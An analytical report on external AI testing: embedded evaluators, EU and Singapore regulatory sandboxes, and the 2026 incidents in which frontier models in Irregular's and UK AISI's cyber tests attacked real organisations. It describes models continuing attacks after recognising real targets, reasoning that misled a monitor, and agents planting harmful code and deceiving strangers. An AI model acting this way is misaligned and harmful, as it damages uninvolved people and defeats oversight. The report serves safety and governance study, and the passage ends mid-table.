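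Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outside evaluators might need to work inside a developer. Outside testers have usually received the finished model shortly before release. They could not have caught problems like the July 2026 attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, because such problems arise much earlier in development. Risks also depend on whether the company monitors all its internal uses of a model and how staff react to a warning. Apollo Research was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

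Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

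| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Known evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier | METR |

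Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners in large banks (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners. He says six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

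Whether six are enough depends on what they are looking for. Suppose they have time to read a random 5% of the company's internal incident reports. If 20 reports show the same bad practice, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64%

If only one report describes a serious incident, the chance of finding it is 5%. A small team can therefore learn a good deal about a company's habits but will probably miss a single event unless an employee mentions it, which makes access to staff especially valuable. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues, and METR has asked developers in general to allow private interviews.

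OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's agreement covers six people for four months. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary commitment by six companies that includes independent evaluation, and they may do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four evaluators credible partners doing valuable work, but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

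### Who chooses the evaluator

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator may worry that it won't be invited back if it criticises a company too sharply. A rival developer has different incentives, and might exaggerate a competitor's faults or understate them in the hope of the same treatment.

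Control over publication is a partial test of an evaluator's independence. Both companies at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to Reuters reporting carried by CNA. Anthropic later became more flexible. It cannot veto METR's findings, and when it removes a passage, METR may publicly dispute the removal without revealing the contents. This is a reasonable compromise, though readers must still take METR's word for how much the missing passage matters. SecureBio has no such freedom in the first tier, so its published reviews deserve a little more caution.

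The pool of qualified evaluators is also small. METR has agreements with both companies, so it can apply the same standards to each, but it could also unintentionally pass one company's secrets to the other, a risk Charnock and colleagues warn about. Apollo Research helped design OpenAI's scheming tests, its chief executive helped arrange the 2025 exchange, and it now assesses OpenAI. None of this is improper, and people with no connection to the industry would probably find much less. But because of these ties, evaluators should disclose their past work for the companies they assess.

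Legislation could prevent developers from refusing evaluation. A US bill, the FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI reportedly supports, would require laboratories to submit new models to independent evaluators, according to InfoCom. If developers could still pick and replace those evaluators, most of the conflict of interest would remain. It would be better if a public body assigned evaluators from an approved list and companies could not easily dismiss one during an investigation.

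## Regulatory and assurance sandboxes in the European Union and Singapore

An authority can also invite companies to test products under its supervision. In such a regulatory sandbox, companies share the authority's guidance rather than software, and each product may run on its company's own systems throughout. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes sandboxes that may be physical, digital or a mixture.

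### Who must set one up, and by when

The EU's AI Act requires all 27 member states to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, moved it to 2 August 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amending law appeared on 24 July and took effect three days later, six days before the original deadline.

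A country can set up its own sandbox, share one with other countries, or join an existing one that gives its companies equivalent coverage. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, may run a sandbox for those bodies.

The amendment also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, open a sandbox for the systems it supervises itself. These are mainly products built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model, such as a developer's own chatbot. These systems are the closest to the models in the previous sections, but the sandbox is optional and gives priority to small and medium-sized companies.

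The Act requires the Commission to set common rules so that the national schemes do not diverge. The Commission circulated a draft in December 2025, and Newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek business report, identifies the binding version as Implementing Regulation 2026/2487.

### From application to exit report

Suppose a small company has written software that ranks job applicants. The steps below combine the amended Article 57, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, with the draft rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025). The final rules may differ in detail.

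1. The company applies. Its software must not be on the market yet, unless the company is about to change it substantially. It may apply together with a partner, such as an employer who wants to use the software.
2. The authority decides within three months, and the company can appeal. The draft tells authorities to consider why the company needs a sandbox, how much regulators could learn, the benefit to the public, how novel the system is, and whether the proposal is mature and economically viable. Small companies go first and pay nothing except for exceptional costs, while larger ones may have to pay a fee.
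3. The two sides agree a sandbox plan, with an end date, the aims, the legal requirements under examination and the safeguards. If the company wants to try the software on real applicants, the plan for that trial goes into the same document.
4. The company develops and tests the software while the authority advises on risks and how to reduce them. The data protection authority takes part too, because CVs contain personal data. If testing reveals a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce, the authority can suspend the tests or end the company's participation.
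5. The authority writes an exit report on what the company did, the results and the lessons. On request, it also provides written proof of the activities that the company completed successfully.

The company can use both documents in its conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk product meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. The assessors must take them "positively into account" and speed up their work to a reasonable extent. But under the draft, leaving a sandbox does not create a presumption that the product complies or give the company permission to sell it.

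The European Commission's *Article 58*, which shows the wording before the amendment, requires every member state to give sandbox participation the same legal effect wherever it took place. This should help companies that want to sell across Europe, but it also means one careless authority could lower the standard in other member states.

A company that only wants field data may not need a sandbox. The Act already let providers test some high-risk systems in real conditions outside one, and the amendment extends this to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For certain other products, each country decides whether to allow such tests.

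### Protection from fines but not from lawsuits

Suppose the trial goes ahead and the software ranks older applicants too low. If the company kept to the plan and followed the authority's guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined under the AI Act. An applicant who missed out on a job may still sue it for damages, because sandbox participants remain liable under ordinary law for harm to other people.

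The protection covers fines under other laws only where the authorities responsible for those laws actively supervised the system and gave guidance. In this example, the company would want the data protection authority involved from the start. The company also needs a lawful reason to use the applicants' data. The Act's special permission to reuse personal data in a sandbox covers only systems developed in the public interest, as the EDPS (2026) points out in its comments on the draft, so a commercial ranking tool would probably not qualify.

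This division seems sensible. A company that fears a fine has a reason to hide faults from the regulator. Removing the fine removes much of that reason, while the applicants who bear the risk keep their right to compensation. The company still has some reason to hide faults, because a report that records one might later help somebody suing the company. A written warning from a rival laboratory creates much the same problem.

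### One finished sandbox

Few national schemes are far enough along to judge. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports a count from August 2025 by Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin. Only Spain had a sandbox operating. Five countries were setting one up, four had announced that they would, and 16 had not communicated any plans, which leaves one country unaccounted for. The UK and Norway, outside the EU, had opened sandboxes for AI products years earlier.

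Spain's sandbox received 44 applications and took in 12 high-risk systems before closing on 12 June 2026, according to Infobae's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer 'sandbox' de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Participants first received training and advice on their legal duties, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally checked them against the Act. The project cost about €4.3 million, an average of roughly €360,000 per system.

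The money also paid for guidance that other companies can use. In December 2025 AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, drew on the sandbox to publish guidelines on complying with the Act. The government describes these technical guides as a practical reference for high-risk systems. This is regulatory learning, since the regulator presumably found out which requirements companies misunderstood. Safety researchers would find a record of how the 12 systems failed much more useful than the guides.

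Other countries may struggle to copy this. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) identifies three problems: capacity, coordination, and attracting providers. Limited capacity makes it harder to attract providers, because an authority with few staff can offer them little. A demanding authority may also drive them away. Marcelin adds that companies may shop around for the least strict sandbox.

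The Commission is still working on coordination, and on 9 September 2026 it proposed a Council recommendation on regulatory sandboxes in general. The recommendation would not be binding, but Divissenko (2026) argues in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* that it is a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

### Singapore pairs companies with testers

Singapore's scheme centred on technical testing. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. They paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pairing combined the deployer's knowledge of the application and its users with the tester's skill in finding faults. The participants shared a way of finding each other and a set of lessons, which the organisers published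 that May.

The pilot's main idea was to test the application rather than the model inside it. A hypothetical hospital tool that drafts discharge letters shows why this matters. The tool searches the patient's notes and passes the relevant ones to a language model, which writes the letter. The hospital is most worried about letters that leave out a drug allergy.

The tester collects 200 patient records. In 40 of them the allergy appears only in a nurse's note, and the other 160 patients have no allergy. The tool leaves the allergy out of 10 letters:

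Share of all letters: 10 ÷ 200 = 5%

Share of letters where the patient had an allergy: 10 ÷ 40 = 25%

The hospital needs the second figure. The tester then examines the intermediate steps. In eight of the 10 cases the search did not find the nurse's note, and in the other two the model received the note but did not use it. Buying a better model would therefore correct at most two of the 10 letters, assuming that the search works independently of the model. A test that gave the model the complete notes could have missed the larger fault, which was in the search.

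The four published lessons fit this example closely:

- Test what matters. The context decides which risks deserve attention, and for this hospital a missing allergy matters far more than an awkward sentence.
- Don't expect existing test data to be fit for purpose. The hospital's old records may contain few allergies that appear in only one note, so the tester may have to write some.
- Look under the hood. The final letters alone could not have shown that the search was to blame.
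- Use language models as judges, but with skill and caution. A model could check thousands of letters, but doctors should first mark a sample themselves and compare their verdicts with the judge's.

The last lesson agrees with the joint tests by government institutes, in which automated judges were often too lenient.

In July 2025 the organisers turned the pilot into a continuing scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, and extended it to agents and to risks such as data leakage and prompt injection. This brings it closer to the concerns of safety research, but the results still depend on what each deployer wants to examine. Because the pilot's 17 applications were tested in different ways, their results can't be ranked or combined, and the pilot is better evidence about how to test applications than about how safe they are.

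### The Finnish SW4E sandbox

A consortium can build a shared sandbox without a regulatory authority. In Finland, researchers at Tampere University built one with DIMECC, a company that coordinates industrial research, as part of a group called SW4E. *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox* (Waseem, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes the open-source prototype. The researchers drew its requirements from interviews with three companies, Bittium, Q4US and Solita, which needed their trials of AI tools to be comparable and reusable.

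The sandbox is a website through which companies and universities run experiments together. When a user sends a prompt, the server checks her identity, her role, and whether her organisation and project have permission. It then passes the prompt to an outside provider such as OpenAI or Hugging Face, and a separate service can remove personal details first. The sandbox logs approvals and other important actions so that a partner can later see who allowed what.

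The system mainly protects organisations from one another. When the researchers tried to reach other organisations' resources and perform administrators' actions without permission, the server blocked them. They did not test whether the system could contain an agent that was attacking it.

Much of the rest is unfinished. The prototype has approval procedures for graphics processors but no actual processors. It has no comprehensive set of automated tests, and the only test file for the service that removes personal details is a placeholder that doesn't test the service. Logging also worked differently in the development and deployed versions until the team noticed. I would not use the prototype with real patient data yet.

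Waseem and colleagues avoid calling this a regulatory sandbox because it has no supervising authority and no formally agreed plan. They also observed that partners cared more about audit records and visible approvals than about what the AI models could do. Three companies are a small sample, but the observation is plausible because a company deciding whether to trust another's experiment needs to know how it was run.

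### What regulators and researchers can learn

The general case for regulatory sandboxes rests partly on evidence from finance. Marcelin cites studies suggesting that sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and raised investment in financial technology. According to an OECD report Marcelin also cites, they may help authorities and new companies talk to each other. The World Bank confirmed the benefits in its own study but warned that paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh them. Higher investment helps companies, but it is poor evidence that regulators got better at recognising dangerous products.

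CybeRights (2026), a policy note on the AI Act's sandboxes, argues that they will deliver their promised benefits only if authorities deliberately design them as "learning infrastructures". The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) interprets the whole Act as a space for continual experiment, and argues that this makes it less stable as regulation. Companies may fairly complain if the rules keep changing, but the trials would be pointless if the rules never changed in response to them.

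Small numbers limit what an authority can learn. Imagine that 22% of all high-risk systems had some serious fault. The chance that 12 systems picked at random would all be free of it is

0.78¹² = 0.05, or 5%

So an authority that found no such fault in 12 systems could not confidently rule out its presence in more than a fifth of the market. The uncertainty is even greater because participants volunteer, and a company that suspects its product is dangerous has good reason to stay away. Like a simulation, a regulatory sandbox can reveal a fault but not how common it is. It can also show that a legal requirement makes no sense in practice.

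Access to the findings is also a problem. Exit reports become public only if both the company and the authority agree, and even the Commission needs the company's agreement to read one. The EDPS complained that the draft had two provisions on publishing exit reports or their main findings, and that it was unclear which applied when a company refused. Researchers will probably learn more from the authorities' annual reports, which must cover incidents and lessons and be made public at least in summary. But a sandbox that opens at the August 2027 deadline need not report until August 2028.

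The EDPS is also concerned about how authorities divide up the work. A sandbox that admits only banks, for example, may reveal the symptoms of a risk but not its cause. A language model that invents facts will do so in a bank and in a hospital, so the EDPS recommends sandboxes for particular technologies as well as particular sectors. This is compatible with Singapore's advice to test applications, because those tests can show which failures come from the model. In the hospital example, testing the application traced eight failures to the search and two to the model, and only those two are relevant to other users of the same model.

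### Market entry or serious risks

Much in the EU rules supports the charge that the sandboxes exist to get products to market. Regulatory learning is one of five objectives in Article 57, alongside innovation, competitiveness and faster market access. Authorities must use their discretion to support innovation. The clearest example is the draft's test of economic viability. The EDPS objected that authorities might find it impossible to apply and that the Act does not mention it. It is also the wrong test for safety research, because an experiment may reveal a serious risk without making money.

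The priority for small companies has a similar effect. It is fair as industrial policy, because large companies can afford their own lawyers. But the models that might help someone build a weapon or break into a network come mostly from large developers, which are not required to enter any of these sandboxes. For those risks, embedded evaluators and the government institutes' own tests look far more useful.

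The schemes are still worth taking seriously. Unfair hiring software and a lost allergy warning are serious for the people they affect. Simulated worlds are worst at predicting what happens outside them, whereas a supervised trial involves the real product, real staff and sometimes members of the public, and a regulator can stop it.

Article 58 requires sandboxes to make it easier for laboratories and individual researchers to take part, and the draft would have authorities publish testing tools developed in a sandbox if they are relevant to compliance and do not infringe intellectual property. A university could apply together with a company that makes an office agent. Before the supervised trial, the university could test the agent in a simulated office and record how it expects the agent to behave in the trial. If the agent then leaked documents in the trial but not in the simulation,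 the researchers would have found a fault in both the agent and the simulation. They should agree with the company on the right to publish before signing the sandbox plan, because the company could refuse afterwards.

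## Irregular: one supplier's test environment used by several developers

The organisers of Singapore's pilot matched companies with specialist testing firms, but developers of the most capable models choose their own testers. Four of these developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, chose Irregular for hacking tests. EDRM (2026) describes Irregular as a Tel Aviv security-testing company formerly known as Pattern Labs. All four developers have since admitted that their models broke into real organisations' systems during those tests.

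### Why developers buy hacking tests

A hacking test needs a target, which for a single puzzle may be only one container. Testing whether a model can carry out a whole attack takes a simulated company with a network, staff accounts and believable files. Developers also need new tests as their models improve. Anthropic began with Cybench in February 2025 and has kept adding benchmarks since, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic says outside partners offer more varied environments and scenarios than it could build alone, and assess its models independently.

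The supplier's independence is limited because, as with embedded evaluators, the developer decides whether to invite it back. But a supplier that writes the scenarios can include some that the developer would not have thought of or would have preferred to avoid. Irregular had earlier tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models and concluded that neither posed a significant risk as an offensive tool. Readers would probably have given that conclusion less weight if it had come from OpenAI's own staff.

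Buying tests also saves money. If a simulated company costs $1 million to build (an invented figure) and four developers use it, each needs to pay only a quarter of the cost. Some work is too expensive to do twice. When OpenAI retrained its open-weight gpt-oss models to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them, it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiments.

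### Thousands of runs in two or three days

Irregular's August 2026 post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, describes a typical job. The company runs thousands of simulations or more on several models, including the one the developer plans to release and another for comparison. It usually has 48 to 72 hours to finish, and it changes the settings between experiments to cover different threats.

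The trouble arose in one of Irregular's most sophisticated test sets, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. One scenario tested whether a model could help a dishonest employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data. The instructions gave the model a fictional company's name and its addresses on Irregular's own network.

Developers switch off their safeguards for these tests, so the isolation of the test environment matters much more. On an ordinary account, Anthropic's filters would have blocked what its models did.

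### An open connection that neither company knew about

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records for signs that Claude had also reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed.

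Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs, the earliest in April. In each incident, Anthropic had told the model that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew. While looking for the flag, the models got into the systems of three real organisations.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
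|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review, finds suspicious transcripts and stops all its cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies all three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI of an incident involving OpenAI's models |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
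| 5 August | Meta confirms that one of its models also broke into another company |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms that Gemini broke into three companies in May |

The fourth incident happened in January, before what had seemed to be the first in April, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had missed it because its first search covered only transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it had wrongly left some out. It found the omitted transcripts in August, while gathering transcripts to give to METR for an outside review.

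Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents, now totaling seven runs, and nothing else as serious.

Irregular's environment had an open connection, so the models did not have to defeat any containment. Some reports called these incidents sandbox escapes, which is misleading because an escape means defeating the containment, as OpenAI's models did before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point.

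### Which incidents had the same cause

The test environment had an open internet connection, and the fictional company in one scenario had the same name as a real website. Either mistake alone would have done much less damage. A model in a sealed environment cannot attack a real company, whatever its name is, and a model with internet access is less likely to attack a real company if nothing connects that company to the task.

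| Developer and model | Disclosed incident | Unintended internet access | Name matched a real website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Four runs, one organisation | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 and a research model | One run each | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | One run | Yes | Apparently not |
| OpenAI, model not named | One website, number of runs not given | Yes | Yes |
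| Meta, Muse Spark | One company | Yes | Probably |
| Google, Gemini | Three companies | Probably | Not known |

OpenAI (2026) most closely matches Anthropic's account. It reports the same unintended connection and the same kind of coincidence over a name, and says that Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents at other laboratories from the same environment. Irregular confirms that the problem with the name affected several customers. One organisation was therefore probably attacked by more than one developer's model, so adding up the companies' disclosures would count some victims twice.

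Meta's statement, in Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), is less detailed. It attributes the incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular and says that the model behaved much as other companies' models had. This establishes the open connection but not the name. Willison (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Google's three incidents happened in a test run by Irregular. The quoted passage does not explain how Gemini came to be online, but the same open connection is the most likely cause.

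Irregular's own account is harder to reconcile with the others. The company says all the disclosures after Anthropic's refer to "the same underlying issue", which came from a single evaluation scenario. That may be true of the name, but it cannot be true of the internet connection, because Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular argued that the cases were not materially separate incidents, and Woodward replied that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. Irregular's post doesn't give the total number of cases.

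Irregular also wrote that it had waited to publish until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly. Google had known about its own incidents since July but said nothing publicly until September, so either Irregular did not yet know about those incidents or it did not consider Google a relevant customer.

UK AISI's incident of the same summer had a different cause, since the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access.

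### Why nobody noticed for months

By Anthropic's first count, the break-ins were very rare:

6 ÷ 141,006 = 0.000043, or about 4 in 100,000 runs

Suppose a careful reviewer had read a random 1% of the runs, about 1,400 transcripts. Each of the six had a 99% chance of being left out, so the chance of including at least one was

1 − 0.99⁶ = 0.059, or about 6%

The seventh run would raise the chance only to about 7%. For a 95% chance, she would have had to read 39% of the runs, or about 55,000 transcripts. She would also have had to recognise the problem, which Irregular says usually appeared late in a run, after hundreds of turns.

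The timetable makes thorough reading impossible anyway. Suppose that a job has 5,000 runs and that a person can read a transcript in 20 minutes, which is optimistic:

5,000 × 20 ÷ 60 = 1,667 hours

To finish in three eight-hour days, Irregular would need about 70 people reading full time.

This volume also makes rare events more likely to happen. If break-ins occurred at a rate of 4 in 100,000, Irregular could expect about one for every five jobs of that size. The estimate is rough, because four of Anthropic's six runs came from one scenario and most of the others may have been properly sealed. Irregular reports a similar figure, fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but does not say how many it ran.

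Sampling transcripts is the wrong way to look for this fault, because the break-ins were rare. The connection was presumably open in every run of the affected scenarios, so a tester who had tried to reach an outside website from inside each environment before the first run would have had a good chance of finding the fault. Amazon's engineers caught their mislabelled sandboxes with a live check of this kind.

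### Who checks the isolation

Anthropic wrote the prompt stating that there was no internet access, and Irregular supplied the environment. Anthropic attributes the result partly to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", which suggests that the two companies understood the set-up differently. The first lesson Irregular lists is to communicate more clearly about each test's set-up.

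The companies have not published their contracts, so outsiders can't tell who had formally agreed to check the connection. Both had good reason to check it. Irregular controlled the network and could test each environment while building it. Anthropic was about to run an unreleased model without its usual filters, and had not confirmed what it was telling the model about the environment.

It would be safest for both Anthropic and Irregular to check that the environment is sealed, provided that each runs its own test. If Anthropic only asks Irregular, it will inherit any mistake Irregular has made. The check also has to be repeated because Irregular changes settings between experiments. A platform that blocks a run when a control is missing, as METR's does at its strict level, would spare both companies some of this work.

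Checking the name was more clearly Irregular's job. Irregular says it normally makes sure a fictional company doesn't share a name with a real one, but missed this website because it was not widely known. It attributes the mistake to human oversight and now plans to repeat the check before each run, because people register new domains all the time. Woodward pointed out that repeated checks would help only if the website appeared after Irregular wrote the scenario, and Irregular has not said which came first.

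### Who watches the runs

Each of Anthropic's seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to the company's later assessment, so a person watching live would have had time to act. Anthropic had already conceded that watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both companies could have read transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

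Irregular argues in its defence that genuine problems are hard to pick out in the logs of a hacking test, because the model is supposed to carry out attacks and ordinary security software flags most of them. This does make the model's actions hard to judge, but it is a poor excuse for missing an outside connection. Any successful connection to the internet from an environment that should be sealed is a fault, and a monitor can detect it without understanding the attack.

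The job is harder if the test allows some internet access, because somebody then has to list the permitted destinations and watch for connections to any others. Irregular argues that such access is sometimes essential, since real attackers use the internet.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning can be persuaded by it. Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

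### Who tells the victims

Anthropic contacted the three organisations itself, three days after identifying the incidents. The two it reached had not noticed anything. By then the earliest incident was about three months old, and the victim of the January break-in waited much longer to be told.

OpenAI reports that the affected third parties were notified but does not say who notified them. Irregular says in its post that it "ensured" they were notified. The Record criticised the post for not saying whether the victims knew. That seems unfair given Irregular's statement, but the post does not include any dates or the number of organisations involved.

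A supplier's other customers need warnings too. Anthropic stopped its own cyber evaluations on 23 July but did not notify Irregular until 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. If other customers were still using the same environment in the meantime, their models could also have reached the internet. None of the companies has said whether this happened. Contracts could prevent such exposure by requiring each side to report a suspected containment failure within hours, before anyone knows how serious it is.

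Google said that its incidents did not warrant public disclosure because Gemini caused no harm to the companies and stopped each time it detected that it had entered a real company's systems. That may be a reason to treat the incidents as minor, but Google also had information about a fault in an environment that its competitors used, and the other developers were publishing their accounts at the time.

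Legal responsibility is still unclear. In SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security company ImmuniWeb, warned that prosecutors must investigate once a victim files a criminal complaint. When The Record examined Irregular's post-mortem, neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had informed regulators. The victims never consented to a test, and a developer and its supplier cannot consent for them by contract.

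### An operational failure or an alignment failure

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the models that they were in a simulation and asked them to break into something, and they did. Evaluation awareness led the models to mistake real organisations for part of the test.

Even the July account contained evidence against this reading. Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real in all four of its runs, but carried on. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model, its most recent, stopped after concluding that it had broken into a real system.

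ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that by 31 August Anthropic was blaming both operational security and the models. On 9 September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they had written. It now identified two faults in the models, recklessness and biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

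The change rests mainly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted a model partway through its transcript and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that it was on the real internet did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour, although the model became more willing to admit that it might do harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown single results from the incident without the history, were much more likely to judge the system real.

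When Anthropic restarted the research model in the same way, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 did somewhat better in one respect. It had assumed that the real company was a permitted target, and it attacked far less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic also built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These percentages don't reliably show how the models behave in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and any model that concluded its surroundings were simulated was right. The differences between the models are more informative, though Anthropic is cautious about using them for precise rankings.

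Irregular, by contrast, wrote that the incident with the matching name shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the website was so badly protected that most leading models could have broken in. That is a reasonable argument about the models' ability to break in, but not about their conduct. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company, whereas Gemini, according to Google, stopped all three times. Three or four runs of each model, on different targets, are too few to say that Gemini is safer, but enough to show that models do not all respond in the same way.

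Most outside critics have focused on operations. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called keeping models off the internet a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec thought Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before selling tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, was more sympathetic and suggested the industry probably needs new best practices. Gray Swan also tests unreleased models for developers, so it faces some of the same risks.

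Anthropic's September account is the more convincing of the company's two, because it rests on experiments and is less flattering to Anthropic's models. It doesn't excuse the companies, though, as Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. Developers run these tests because they don't yet know how a model will behave without its safeguards, so they can't rely on the model's good behaviour to contain it.

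### What Irregular and its customers changed

Irregular disabled the affected test and reviewed its logs. It has also promised more manual review of what models do and an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Semafor, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the company had cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new containment process. This is the safest response, but by Irregular's own argument it makes the tests less realistic. Low scores in the meantime may therefore understate what an attacker with internet access could do.

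Irregular also plans a white paper on running such tests safely, and OpenAI intends to contribute. Woodward complained that the August post gave no dates, no names of people responsible for each correction and no way for an outsider to verify the improvements. The white paper could supply all of these, but Irregular had not announced a publication date.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks and resumed them on 31 August, according to Reuters. Outside testers must now meet certain requirements before they run such a model without its cyber safeguards. Anthropic has also built monitors that can block attempts to leave a sandbox as they happen, and in its tests they reliably caught behaviour like that in the incidents. Its pre-release tests now include a deliberately misconfigured puzzle with no permitted solution, to see whether a model gives up or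 looks for a solution elsewhere. Stating clearly in the prompt which systems a model may attack would take even less effort, but none of the four prompts did this.

OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, decides on requests for internet access, and sets rules for monitoring runs, stopping them and reporting incidents. Meta said it was investigating.

Anthropic's outside review is the most likely to add new facts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had called for independent investigations of serious incidents involving agents, with access to the models and their training data. By 9 September, METR had signed an agreement with Anthropic for an initial eight weeks that lets it read transcripts from outside the incident period and hear confidential information from staff.

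METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents yet. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's 5 November report, on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research, belongs to a separate project. The agreement on the incidents, as Anthropic describes it, covers Anthropic's transcripts and employees and does not mention Irregular's. METR may therefore be able to explain why the models kept going, but it would need access to Irregular's configuration records and staff to explain why the connection was open.

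## The UK AI Security Institute's incident of July 2026 and the rebuilding of its test environment

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access, whereas the open connection in Irregular's environment was a mistake. A few of UK AISI's agents used their access against people and organisations that were not involved in the test.

### Ten runs out of 122

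Between 25 and 28 July, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had internet access because a capable human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. The institute switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, to find out the most the models could do. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems.

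The institute counted 19 unauthorized actions by agents on the live internet, spread across 10 of the runs (about 8%). Broadly, the agents tried to insert harmful code into real software and to deceive strangers into helping them. The institute has found no resulting harm, although some of the actions had a limited effect outside the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
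|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
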